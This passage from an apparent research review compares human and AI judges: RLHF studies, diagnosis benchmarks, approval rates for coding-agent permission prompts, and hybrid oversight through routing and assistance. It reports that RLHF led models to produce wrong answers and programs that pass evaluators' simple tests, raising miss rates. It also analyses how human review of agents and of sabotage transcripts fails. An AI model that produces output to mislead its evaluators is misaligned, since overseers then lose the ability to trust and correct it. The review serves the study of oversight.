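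The experiment had two tasks. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run the code. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

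After the training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more correct.

| Task | What the reward imitated | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All verdicts wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | People's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Reading | Chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
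| Programming | People's habit of running a few simple tests | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call an approved mistake a false positive, but for an overseer looking for mistakes it is a miss. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance.

A drop in effort doesn't explain the increase in miss rates. The readers used their full three minutes on both sets of outputs. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. A change in the questions doesn't explain the increase either, because the miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

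For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests, and they were harder to read. When the researchers rewarded the model for correct programs instead, it misled people far less often.

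Each task had only one time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses the limit caused. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so more time would presumably have helped on those. No model judged these outputs, but comparing one with the people would have been unfair to the people, because training had favoured outputs that people accept. A comparison using outputs from a model trained to satisfy an AI grader would be unfair to that grader for the same reason. Anyone who compares judges on a model's outputs should therefore find out which judge the model was trained to satisfy.

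### Microsoft's diagnosis system

Nori and colleagues' study is a good test of how much tools matter, because Microsoft later gave physicians the references they had lacked at first. The team turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In each, the physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the findings. In Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes expensive tests of little value.

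In the 2025 preprint, 21 general physicians were right 19.9% of the time on the 56 most recent cases, and the best scored 41%. MAI-DxO scored 85.5% on all 304 cases at its most accurate setting, and did about as well on the recent ones. The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the cases are published online. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which gave them a reason to hurry.

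Spending on tests doesn't explain the gap. The physicians' questions and tests would have cost an average of $2,963 a case, while a cheaper setting of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for about $2,400.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had denied physicians textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The second objection is weaker, because the 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses and even the best scored less than half as much as the AI. But testing more generalists would not show how specialists would have done.

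In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* that answer part of the objection about tools. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that physicians could now use textbooks and the internet. The scores below come from a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The last column divides the AI's odds of being right by the physicians' odds, because percentage-point gaps are hard to compare when the scores are so far apart.

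| Cases | Physicians | AI | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 points | 17 |
| Very hard, with references | 36% | 83% | 47 points | 9 |
| Emergency admissions | 47% | 80% | 33 points | 5 |

References narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points, a little under a quarter. Their legitimate use may account for less than that if any physician found the published case online. The gap was smaller still on more typical cases. Tools and case choice together seem to explain a bit under half of the original gap. This is a rough estimate, because the rows may differ in other ways, such as which physicians took part.

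It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from testing generalists. 박, citing the technology site TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI with such broad knowledge should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. Microsoft tested no specialists or teams, so its results can't show that the AI would beat a hospital on the hardest cases. The emergency cases are a better guide to the AI's advantage over generalists, who do see such patients. The 33-point gap there is still very large.

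The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues say they couldn't measure false positives. A diagnostician who always suspects a rare disease isn't penalized on these cases, but in a clinic would send many healthy people for needless tests. According to KSL, the researchers will next test how well the system triages patients in Boston emergency department waiting rooms, where many people probably have nothing seriously wrong.

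### Attention over a session

People's performance can also change during a test. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, those who saw the planted dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic reports that its classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

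Fatigue is the most obvious of at least three possible explanations. After 50 harmless prompts, even alert testers may have adopted a stricter threshold for flagging one, as searchers do when targets are rare. Also, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

The testers' answers to ordinary prompts could help separate these explanations. If they had refused 1% of ordinary commands at the start and only their threshold had then moved, they should have refused about 0.13% by the end. If they had instead stopped reading and refused prompts at random, they would have refused ordinary and dangerous commands at about the same rate. To account for the quick clickers, an experimenter could choose at random, before each session, which prompt to replace, and count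 the testers who stopped before reaching it.

A short test overstates how well people will perform when they do the job all day. If reviewers work four-hour shifts, the comparison should include their performance in the fourth hour.

### What an approval rate can show

Outside experiments, the only published number is often the share of requests people approve. Anthropic said in an engineering post that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

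The rate alone can't show this, because it depends on how many requests deserve refusal:

approval rate = 1 − base rate × TPR − (1 − base rate) × FPR.

If 1% of requests are dangerous, very different reviewers can have the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (TPR) | Ordinary requests refused (FPR) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
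| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99% |

A perfect reviewer would approve every ordinary action, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's classifier approves 99.6% of ordinary actions and would look more careless than the users if judged by its approval rate.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests, which shows that they don't approve everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because they want the work done slightly differently. Unsatisfactory plans are surely more common than dangerous commands, so the two rates could differ this much even if users read both with equal care.

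The prompts that people answer aren't a fair sample of what agents do. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and about half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that approve some commands automatically. These settings remove many routine requests, which should make the remaining prompts riskier on average. They also remove many approvals from the least cautious users. Both effects should lower the approval rate for the prompts that remain, so users as a whole probably let through more than 97% of what their agents do.

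The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, because every one of them should have been refused. Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference also suggests inattention, but users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower even with the same amount of harm.

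### Pay and hidden checks

The way an evaluator pays people affects how they judge. Wen and colleagues paid their readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. If people can judge as many items as they like, a bonus like this may reward speed rather than care. A reader who is right 75% of the time after three minutes and 60% after one would earn about $52 an hour by taking three minutes per item and $144 by taking one. Wen and colleagues' readers used their full three minutes, so they don't seem to have rushed.

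The programmers' pay also depended on the confidence they stated. A verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid best even for someone guessing at random. That person could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues had wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities. An evaluator who wants to compare people's calibration with a model's could instead reduce pay in proportion to the squared error of the stated confidence, so that people expect to earn the most by reporting their confidence honestly.

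Hidden checks are items with known answers that the evaluator mixes in with the rest, as in the DeepFact study, where full pay depended on them. They catch some inattentive people, though very easy checks confirm only minimal attention. A handful of checks is also a crude filter. If an evaluator hides five and drops anyone who gets two or more wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time has an 8% chance of being dropped, and someone guessing between two answers has a 19% chance of getting through.

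Dropping people also changes whom the test describes. That suits an employer who will screen reviewers with the same checks. But nobody screens the users of a coding agent, so a study of how well they protect themselves has to include the inattentive ones. The evaluator should set the rule for dropping people before seeing the results, report scores with and without them, and disclose any discarded model answers just as fully.

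### Judges who use AI themselves

If people work remotely with a chatbot open, their "human" score may partly be a model's score. Suppose that workers are right 70% of the time on their own, a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a third of the workers copy its answers. The workers' average would be 77%, so the chatbot's lead would shrink from 20 points to 13. A majority vote would also pick up the chatbot's mistakes. If the same workers supply the gold labels, a similar model's score will be inflated instead, because the model will agree with the labels even where both are wrong.

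Evaluators usually forbid AI use and have to trust that people comply, though the scores can sometimes suggest that they did. Nori and colleagues told their physicians not to use language models. The physicians averaged 20%, while GPT-4o with a simple prompt solved 49% of the full set of cases, so they can't have been copying from it very often. This check works only when the model is much better than the people. When the two are close, the evaluator could have some people work under supervision and compare their scores with those of people working at home.

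Banning AI from the test is a mistake if reviewers will be free to use it in their real job, because the test then measures them under conditions they won't work in. The evaluator can instead allow AI, record how reviewers use it, and report the result as that of a hybrid judge.

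## Hybrid judges

People and models can share judging in two main ways. In routing, the model decides the items it is confident about, and people decide the rest on their own. In assistance, people decide after seeing some of the model's work, such as the evidence it found or its verdict. An overseer can also combine the two by sending people the items the model is unsure about, along with its evidence.

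The aim of combining human and model judges is complementarity, which means the combination is more accurate than either the human or the model alone. The PhD students who audited a model's challenges to their labels achieved this on the DeepFact test claims. On average, though, the combinations researchers have tested do not achieve it.

### The baseline to beat

Suppose a person judges 70% of items correctly, a model judges 85% correctly, and the person with the model's help judges 80% correctly. A study that compares the person with and without help will report a gain of 10 percentage points. But an overseer who has the model would lose 5 points by letting the assisted person decide. Beating unaided people is an easier test than beating the model, because a person can pass it by copying a stronger model's answers.

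*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured how far apart the two baselines are. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.64 is a difference of 6.4 points.

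| Combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One experiment, which used the same set-up for different tasks, shows the pattern in the last two rows. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the combination 90%. Across the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

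The baseline of "the better of the two" is slightly too demanding. If a person and a model are both truly 80% accurate and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher of the two measured scores will average about 81%. A combination that was also 80% accurate would then seem about a point worse. This bias is largest when the two accuracies are close, so it can't explain the large loss where the AI was clearly better.

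Results for generative AI are similar. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the newer studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by a g of 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments excluded. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual entries may be wrong. A bigger problem is that the studies behind the other 1,784 results didn't test the AI alone, so they can't show whether it would have done better without the person.

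### CriticGPT

An early attempt to help people oversee a model shows why assisted people may match a model without outperforming it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the bugs planted by other contractors than CriticGPT did.

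Assisted contractors started from CriticGPT's review and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided people, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than unaided people's. The contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, which fits these results because deleting comments can remove false alarms without catching any missed bugs.

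CriticGPT could also raise fewer false alarms by writing shorter reviews, so a fair test compares the human-CriticGPT team with a version of the model that makes equally few false claims. McAleese and colleagues made that comparison and found the team more thorough. The team achieved complementarity in that sense, but the comparison used bugs that a human rater had already noticed, which probably favoured the human reviewers.

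### Why the mistakes have to differ

A person can correct a model's mistake only if the person gets that item right. If a model is right on 80 of 100 items and a person on 75, how well they could do together depends on how many items they both get wrong.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 75 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 5 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 0 |
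| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Best possible routing | 95 | 80 |

The best possible routing picks a correct judge whenever there is one. If the person's mistakes are independent of the model's, it gets 95 items right, 15 more than the model alone. It brings no improvement over the model alone if the person is wrong on every item the model gets wrong, even though both judges are as accurate as before.

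Real routing also has to rely on a guess about who is right. The hybrid gains an item over the model when the person is sent one that only the person gets right, and loses an item when the person is sent one that only the model gets right. Here there are 15 items to gain and 20 to lose, so sending items at random would make the hybrid worse than the model. Routing therefore needs a signal that separates these two kinds of item, usually the model's confidence.

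### The gain from routing

Jain and colleagues calculated the model's confidence from its 50 attempts at each sentence. On average, about 33 attempts passed the format check, and the confidence was the share of those that gave the majority answer. When confidence was 0.62 (about 20 of 33 attempts) or lower, people's majority vote replaced the model's verdict.

| | Sentences | Model | People's majority vote |
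|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| Confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The figures for the 1,638 sentences follow from the other two rows.)

People were worse than the model overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about. The gain from routing is the share of sentences that went to people, multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

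280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points.

Adding this to the model's 87.7% gives the hybrid's 89.3%. The people and the model really do complement each other, and the gain amounts to 30 more sentences judged correctly out of 1,918. At about 5.5 ratings per sentence and 25 ratings an hour, the people spent roughly 61 hours on the 280 sentences, or about two hours for each extra correct judgment. That may be a reasonable amount of time for a benchmark that thousands of developers will use, and far too much for checking ordinary chatbot answers.

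Both the routing and the verdict relied on the model's 50 attempts, so a version with a single attempt could not have routed anything this way. Counting "can't confidently assess" as an error lowered the hybrid's score, because a real system could use the model's verdict whenever a person declined to answer, and that verdict would still be right about 60% of the time.

Jain and colleagues also picked the cut-off of 0.62 on the test data, which tends to inflate the gain. The hybrid beat the model at a range of cut-offs below 0.74, so the result doesn't depend on that exact value. The 0.62 cut-off also worked with ratings that people gave later. But those ratings covered the same 280 sentences and model verdicts, so they can't rule out that the model did unusually badly on these sentences by chance.

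### What to show people

People beat the model on the 280 sentences, so the earlier meta-analysis suggests that assistance should help there. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. "Evidence" here means quotations the model selected from web pages. Whenever people saw this evidence, they also saw the model's search results.

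| What people saw | Accuracy on the 280 | When the model was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
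| Three other mixtures of reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Giving people evidence alone was the only form of help that clearly raised their accuracy overall. It helped when the model was right and did no harm when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the model was right, but it also made people over-rely on the model, so they followed it when it was wrong and did worse than they would have without it.

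Whether a visible verdict helps on balance depends on how often the model is right. Showing evidence, reasoning and verdict added about 15 points when the model was right and cost about 16 when it was wrong. If the model is right on a share m of the items, the net effect is

14.7 × m − 16.5 × (1 − m).

At an m of 60.5%, this gives a gain of 2.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. If m were below about 53%, showing people the verdict would make them less accurate. If the effects were the same on the model's confident verdicts, where m is 92%, people would gain about 12 points. Showing the verdict would therefore look very effective in a study of those items, even though the overseer would do at least as well by accepting the model's verdict without asking anyone.

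The advantage of evidence alone is less certain than it looks in the table. Its improvement over the unaided group had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine forms of help. If none of them had an effect, at least one would still appear to help this much about one time in ten. Evidence alone also wasn't significantly better than most of the other forms. "No clear change" doesn't rule out harm, since some of the groups that saw less of the model's output also did somewhat worse when the model was wrong, though not significantly.

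Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions, offering people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. With the bonus, seeing the model's evidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, a smaller gain than without the bonus and one that could be due to chance. The bonus also did not eliminate over-reliance. On the sentences the model had got wrong, unaided people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, but people who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided people.

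### How much of the benefit lasted

The study's best result, 91.3%, came from a separate round in which everyone saw the evidence and several people rated each sentence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which gives a gain over the model of

280 / 1,918 × (84.5 − 60.5) = 3.5 points.

Jain and colleagues compare this with the 89.3% from routing to unaided people in the first round. But nobody worked unaided in the evidence round, and everyone from the earlier experiments could take part in it, so the 2-point difference includes anything they had learned in between.

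A final round tested unaided and assisted people at the same time. This was the round in which unaided individuals scored 82.7%, which cut the model's lead over them from 12.6 points to 5. Their majority vote reached 85.8%, within 2 points of the model. (The first round's majority vote is 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in the appendix, with no explanation. If the higher figure is right, majority votes hardly improved.)

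Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Extra time may be another reason. People completed 25.2 ratings an hour in the first round and 13.0 in the last. The second figure averages four groups, three of which had a model's help, and every form of help had slowed people down in the earlier experiments, so the unaided group was probably faster than 13 an hour. But if it had kept up its old pace, the other three groups would have had to average about nine an hour, when people in the evidence round had managed 14.8. The unaided people therefore probably slowed down too. Some may have done so because practice had taught them what to check, which would make the two explanations hard to separate. The people who kept coming back may also have been better at the task from the start.

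| Round | Ratings per sentence | One person, on the 280 | Majority, on the 280 | Routing, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, unaided | 5.5 | Not reported | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Evidence round | Up to 6.4 | 75.1% | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Last, unaided | 3.6 | 74.1% | About 78% | 90.3% |
| Last, with evidence | 3.6 | Not reported | About 80% | 90.5% |

(The last two majority figures follow from the routing results.)

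The evidence round still beats the last unaided round by a percentage point, or about 19 sentences. Most of this lead seems to come from pooling more ratings per sentence, since individuals were almost as accurate without evidence (74.1%) as with it (75.1%). If three independent people were each right 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time. With five people, it would be right 90% of the time.

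In the last round, where panels were the same size, showing people evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Choosing the best cut-off for each group separately raised the difference to 0.3 points. Showing people everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, lowered the accuracy of individuals on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and routing to them reached only 88.9%.

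The lasting benefit in this study came from routing, which beat the model by 1.6 points with new people and by 2.6 with experienced ones. Evidence seems to have helped people who were new to the task, by about 6 points on the difficult sentences, or 0.9 points overall after routing. That gain could still be worthwhile for a company whose raters leave after a few weeks, but a team that keeps its raters might do better to spend the money on practice or on more ratings per item.

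### Tests with newer models

The model in this study was a trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old. Rishub Jain, the study's lead author, has since led two broader tests with newer models, and routing didn't help much in either.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini with 416 people, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items, including transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging a task. Both teams set their cut-offs on separate items.

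| Study | Model alone | People's majority vote | Only people right | Change from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | Not reported | +1.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 8.9% | +0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 65.3% | 62.5% | 12.7% | −0.3 points |

(The −0.3 is an average over 260 combinations of data set, model and routing method, measured from the better of the person and the model.)

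The gain of 0.4 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' test is about four items out of 952 and could easily be chance. The gain was small because people also struggled with the items that confused the model. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. In the DeepMind study, people outscored the model by about 11 points on such items. For deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC of about 0.5).

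People could in principle have helped more in Shi and colleagues' test. The best possible routing would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The actual methods achieved almost none of this gain, because neither the models' confidence nor agreement among the people distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough. The AUC for this distinction was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the people.

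Shi and colleagues call the 12.7 points an "opportunity", but no routing method could have captured all of it. Two judges who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins would each be right half the time, and at least one would be right on 75% of questions. By the same measure, their opportunity would be 25 points, none of which a routing method could use. The same caution applies to the finding that people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's (a correlation of 0.41) than the two models' mistakes did with each other (0.60). The lower overlap could arise because people have knowledge the models lack or because they sometimes click carelessly.

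The similar scores of people and models are also weak evidence about oversight in general. Shi and colleagues kept only data sets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a combination can't improve much on a judge that is nearly perfect. For example, they dropped a test of finding backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. This makes sense for studying complementarity, but it excludes the tasks on which models already outperform people.

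### Help that makes people less useful

Assistance did worse than routing in the newer tests, at least for catching the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the items it was least sure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17 points on items the model got right and by a statistically unclear 5 points on items it got wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help.

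Shi and colleagues found clearer signs of harm. They tried showing people three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, and also tried having Gemini split each task into smaller questions and answer the ones it was confident about. The table compares each group with the model that helped it.

| | Accuracy overall | Where the model was wrong | Best possible routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
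| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | About 72% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | About 71% |

With Gemini's help, people became 2 points more accurate, but the highest accuracy that any routing method could then reach fell by 5 points. People had become less useful as a check on Gemini because they now made more of the same mistakes it did. An evaluator who looked only at people's accuracy would miss this. Help also made people less accurate on plans that would have had an agent do something unsafe. Their accuracy on these fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

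Some of this may come from poor help rather than from too much trust in it. The assistants had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two of the factual data sets. On one of these, showing three answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, presumably because the right answer often wasn't among them. But people also missed right answers they were shown. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and one of its other two was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection test, and 16% in a test of which reply a user would prefer. Shi and colleagues also did not assign people to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill.

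Splitting a task into parts can also leave out the question the overseer wants answered. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini divided a suspicious conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and none of them was about whether the AI was behaving deceptively. Splitting tasks this way improved accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three of the other data sets but did not improve the detection of deception.

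Comparisons of assisted and unaided people can easily go wrong, and Shi and colleagues caught two such mistakes in their own data. On one data set, the unaided group included old ratings by mistake, so it had about seven votes per question, compared with three in the assisted groups. The larger panels voted more accurately, which made help look harmful when it wasn't. On another data set, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none of the answers from people whose screen limited what they could enter. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of help on that data set.

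### Centaur evaluations

Most benchmarks test models alone, so developers get no credit for making a model that works well with people. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve a task together. They argue that such tests would steer developers towards AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly.

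*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case and answers the objection that people are slow and expensive to test. It proposes testing models alone as a cheap first step, using simulated people while developing ways for people and AI to work together, and saving tests with real people for systems close to release. It also points out that tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon already test a person and an AI together.

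Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly about which kind of AI developers should build, and their argument doesn't depend on teams being more accurate than models today. For choosing a judge, a centaur score has the same baseline problem as any other assisted score. Their main question is how much more a person can achieve with an AI, and with a strong model that gain can be large even if the person contributes nothing. An evaluator deciding whether to keep the person also has to test the model alone on the same items.

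Simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real reviewers in studies of over-reliance. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that today's simulations probably understate fatigue and cognitive biases, and want to use them only for early screening. A simulated reviewer that never gets tired or takes shortcuts could make a form of help look safe when it would lead real reviewers to accept the model's mistakes.

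## Reviews of published comparisons and tests for replacing human judges

Most of the errors described so far, such as small panels of judges and thresholds chosen on the test data, were found in individual studies. Researchers can learn how common these errors are by reviewing many comparisons together.

### What reviews have found

Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, the studies that supply the human scores that models are judged against. They based the review on a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, with recommendations drawn from the literature on measurement and on AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists the failings that such reviews have documented: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different items, and results with no estimate of uncertainty.

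Benchmarks define "human performance" differently. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, describes one that averaged its judges' scores, another that used their majority vote and a third that used the agreement between them. Some also added an "expert" score, typically from researchers who had helped to build the data set. The same model could therefore be above human level by one definition and below it by another.

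Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report any differences between the test people took and the test the model took. If they summarise human performance with something other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they should justify that choice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

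A similar, earlier review in medicine, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), covered 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning systems with clinicians on medical images. The median study tested five clinicians. Only 14 studies reported a sample size calculation, and 58 had a high overall risk of bias. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, the median test set had 44% positive cases, far more than a screening programme would see. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Of these, 23 described it as superior, and none of the 23 mentioned a need for further trials on new patients.

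*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a later review of cancer research, reported an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. A few large studies can raise the average even if the typical study has no more clinicians than before, so this isn't necessarily an improvement.

These reviews show how common a flaw is, but not how much it changed each result. Some flaws favour one side. For example, choosing a threshold on the test data favours the model. Others, such as having only four experts, mostly make the result less certain. Nagendran and colleagues chose not to pool the results because the studies covered such different specialties and outcomes.

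Measuring the effect of a flaw requires removing it and repeating the test, as Microsoft did when it let physicians use references. Nagendran and colleagues describe a system that diagnosed childhood cataracts with 98% accuracy in a non-randomised test. When its developers tested it again under stricter conditions, in a randomised trial, it reached 87%, while senior consultants reached 99%. Part of the system's 11-point drop may reflect different patients.

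Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) compared the labels in AI benchmarks with people's answers. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, 117 people answered 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and other people's beliefs. They agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

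An average agreement of 70% with the labels doesn't mean that 30% of the labels were wrong. The average would be 70% if everyone rejected the label on 30% of the questions and accepted it on the rest, or if people split 70 to 30 in favour of the label on every question. In the second case, a majority vote of a large group would match every label. Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective topics, so their figure doesn't apply to benchmarks in general.

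### Uncertainty from having few judges

A study that tests people samples twice, once from all the possible items and once from all the possible judges. Many reports allow only for the first. If individual accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of five randomly chosen judges has a standard error of 8 / √5, or about 3.6 points, however many items they rate. The full formula, when every judge rates every item, is

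variance of the average = judge variance / judges + item variance / items + remaining variance / (judges × items).

The table applies it to judges who are right 80% of the time on average, with item difficulty varying by 22 points.

| Judges | Items | Verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.7 points |
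| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.4 points |

Treating the first study's 1,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 4.0. Even 4.0 understates the uncertainty, because the researchers would have to estimate the spread between judges from only five people. This widens the 95% interval to about 10 points either way, even with unlimited items. A model that scored 7 points higher than these five people would therefore not have been shown to outperform the population they came from.

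This extra uncertainty disappears if the claim concerns only those five people. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model beats its five fact-checkers only needs to sample items. But most published claims are about "experts" or "humans", so the judges are a sample of a larger group.

A model has no equivalent population of judges, so rerunning it measures how much its verdicts vary between runs but not how much people vary. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark of how well models can predict an individual's reasoning, therefore resampled its 54 participants 1,000 times and recalculated the results each time. On one of its two tasks, every model's interval lay below the human one. On the other, the intervals overlapped, and the paper does not claim a difference.

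### Crossed designs and mixed-effects models

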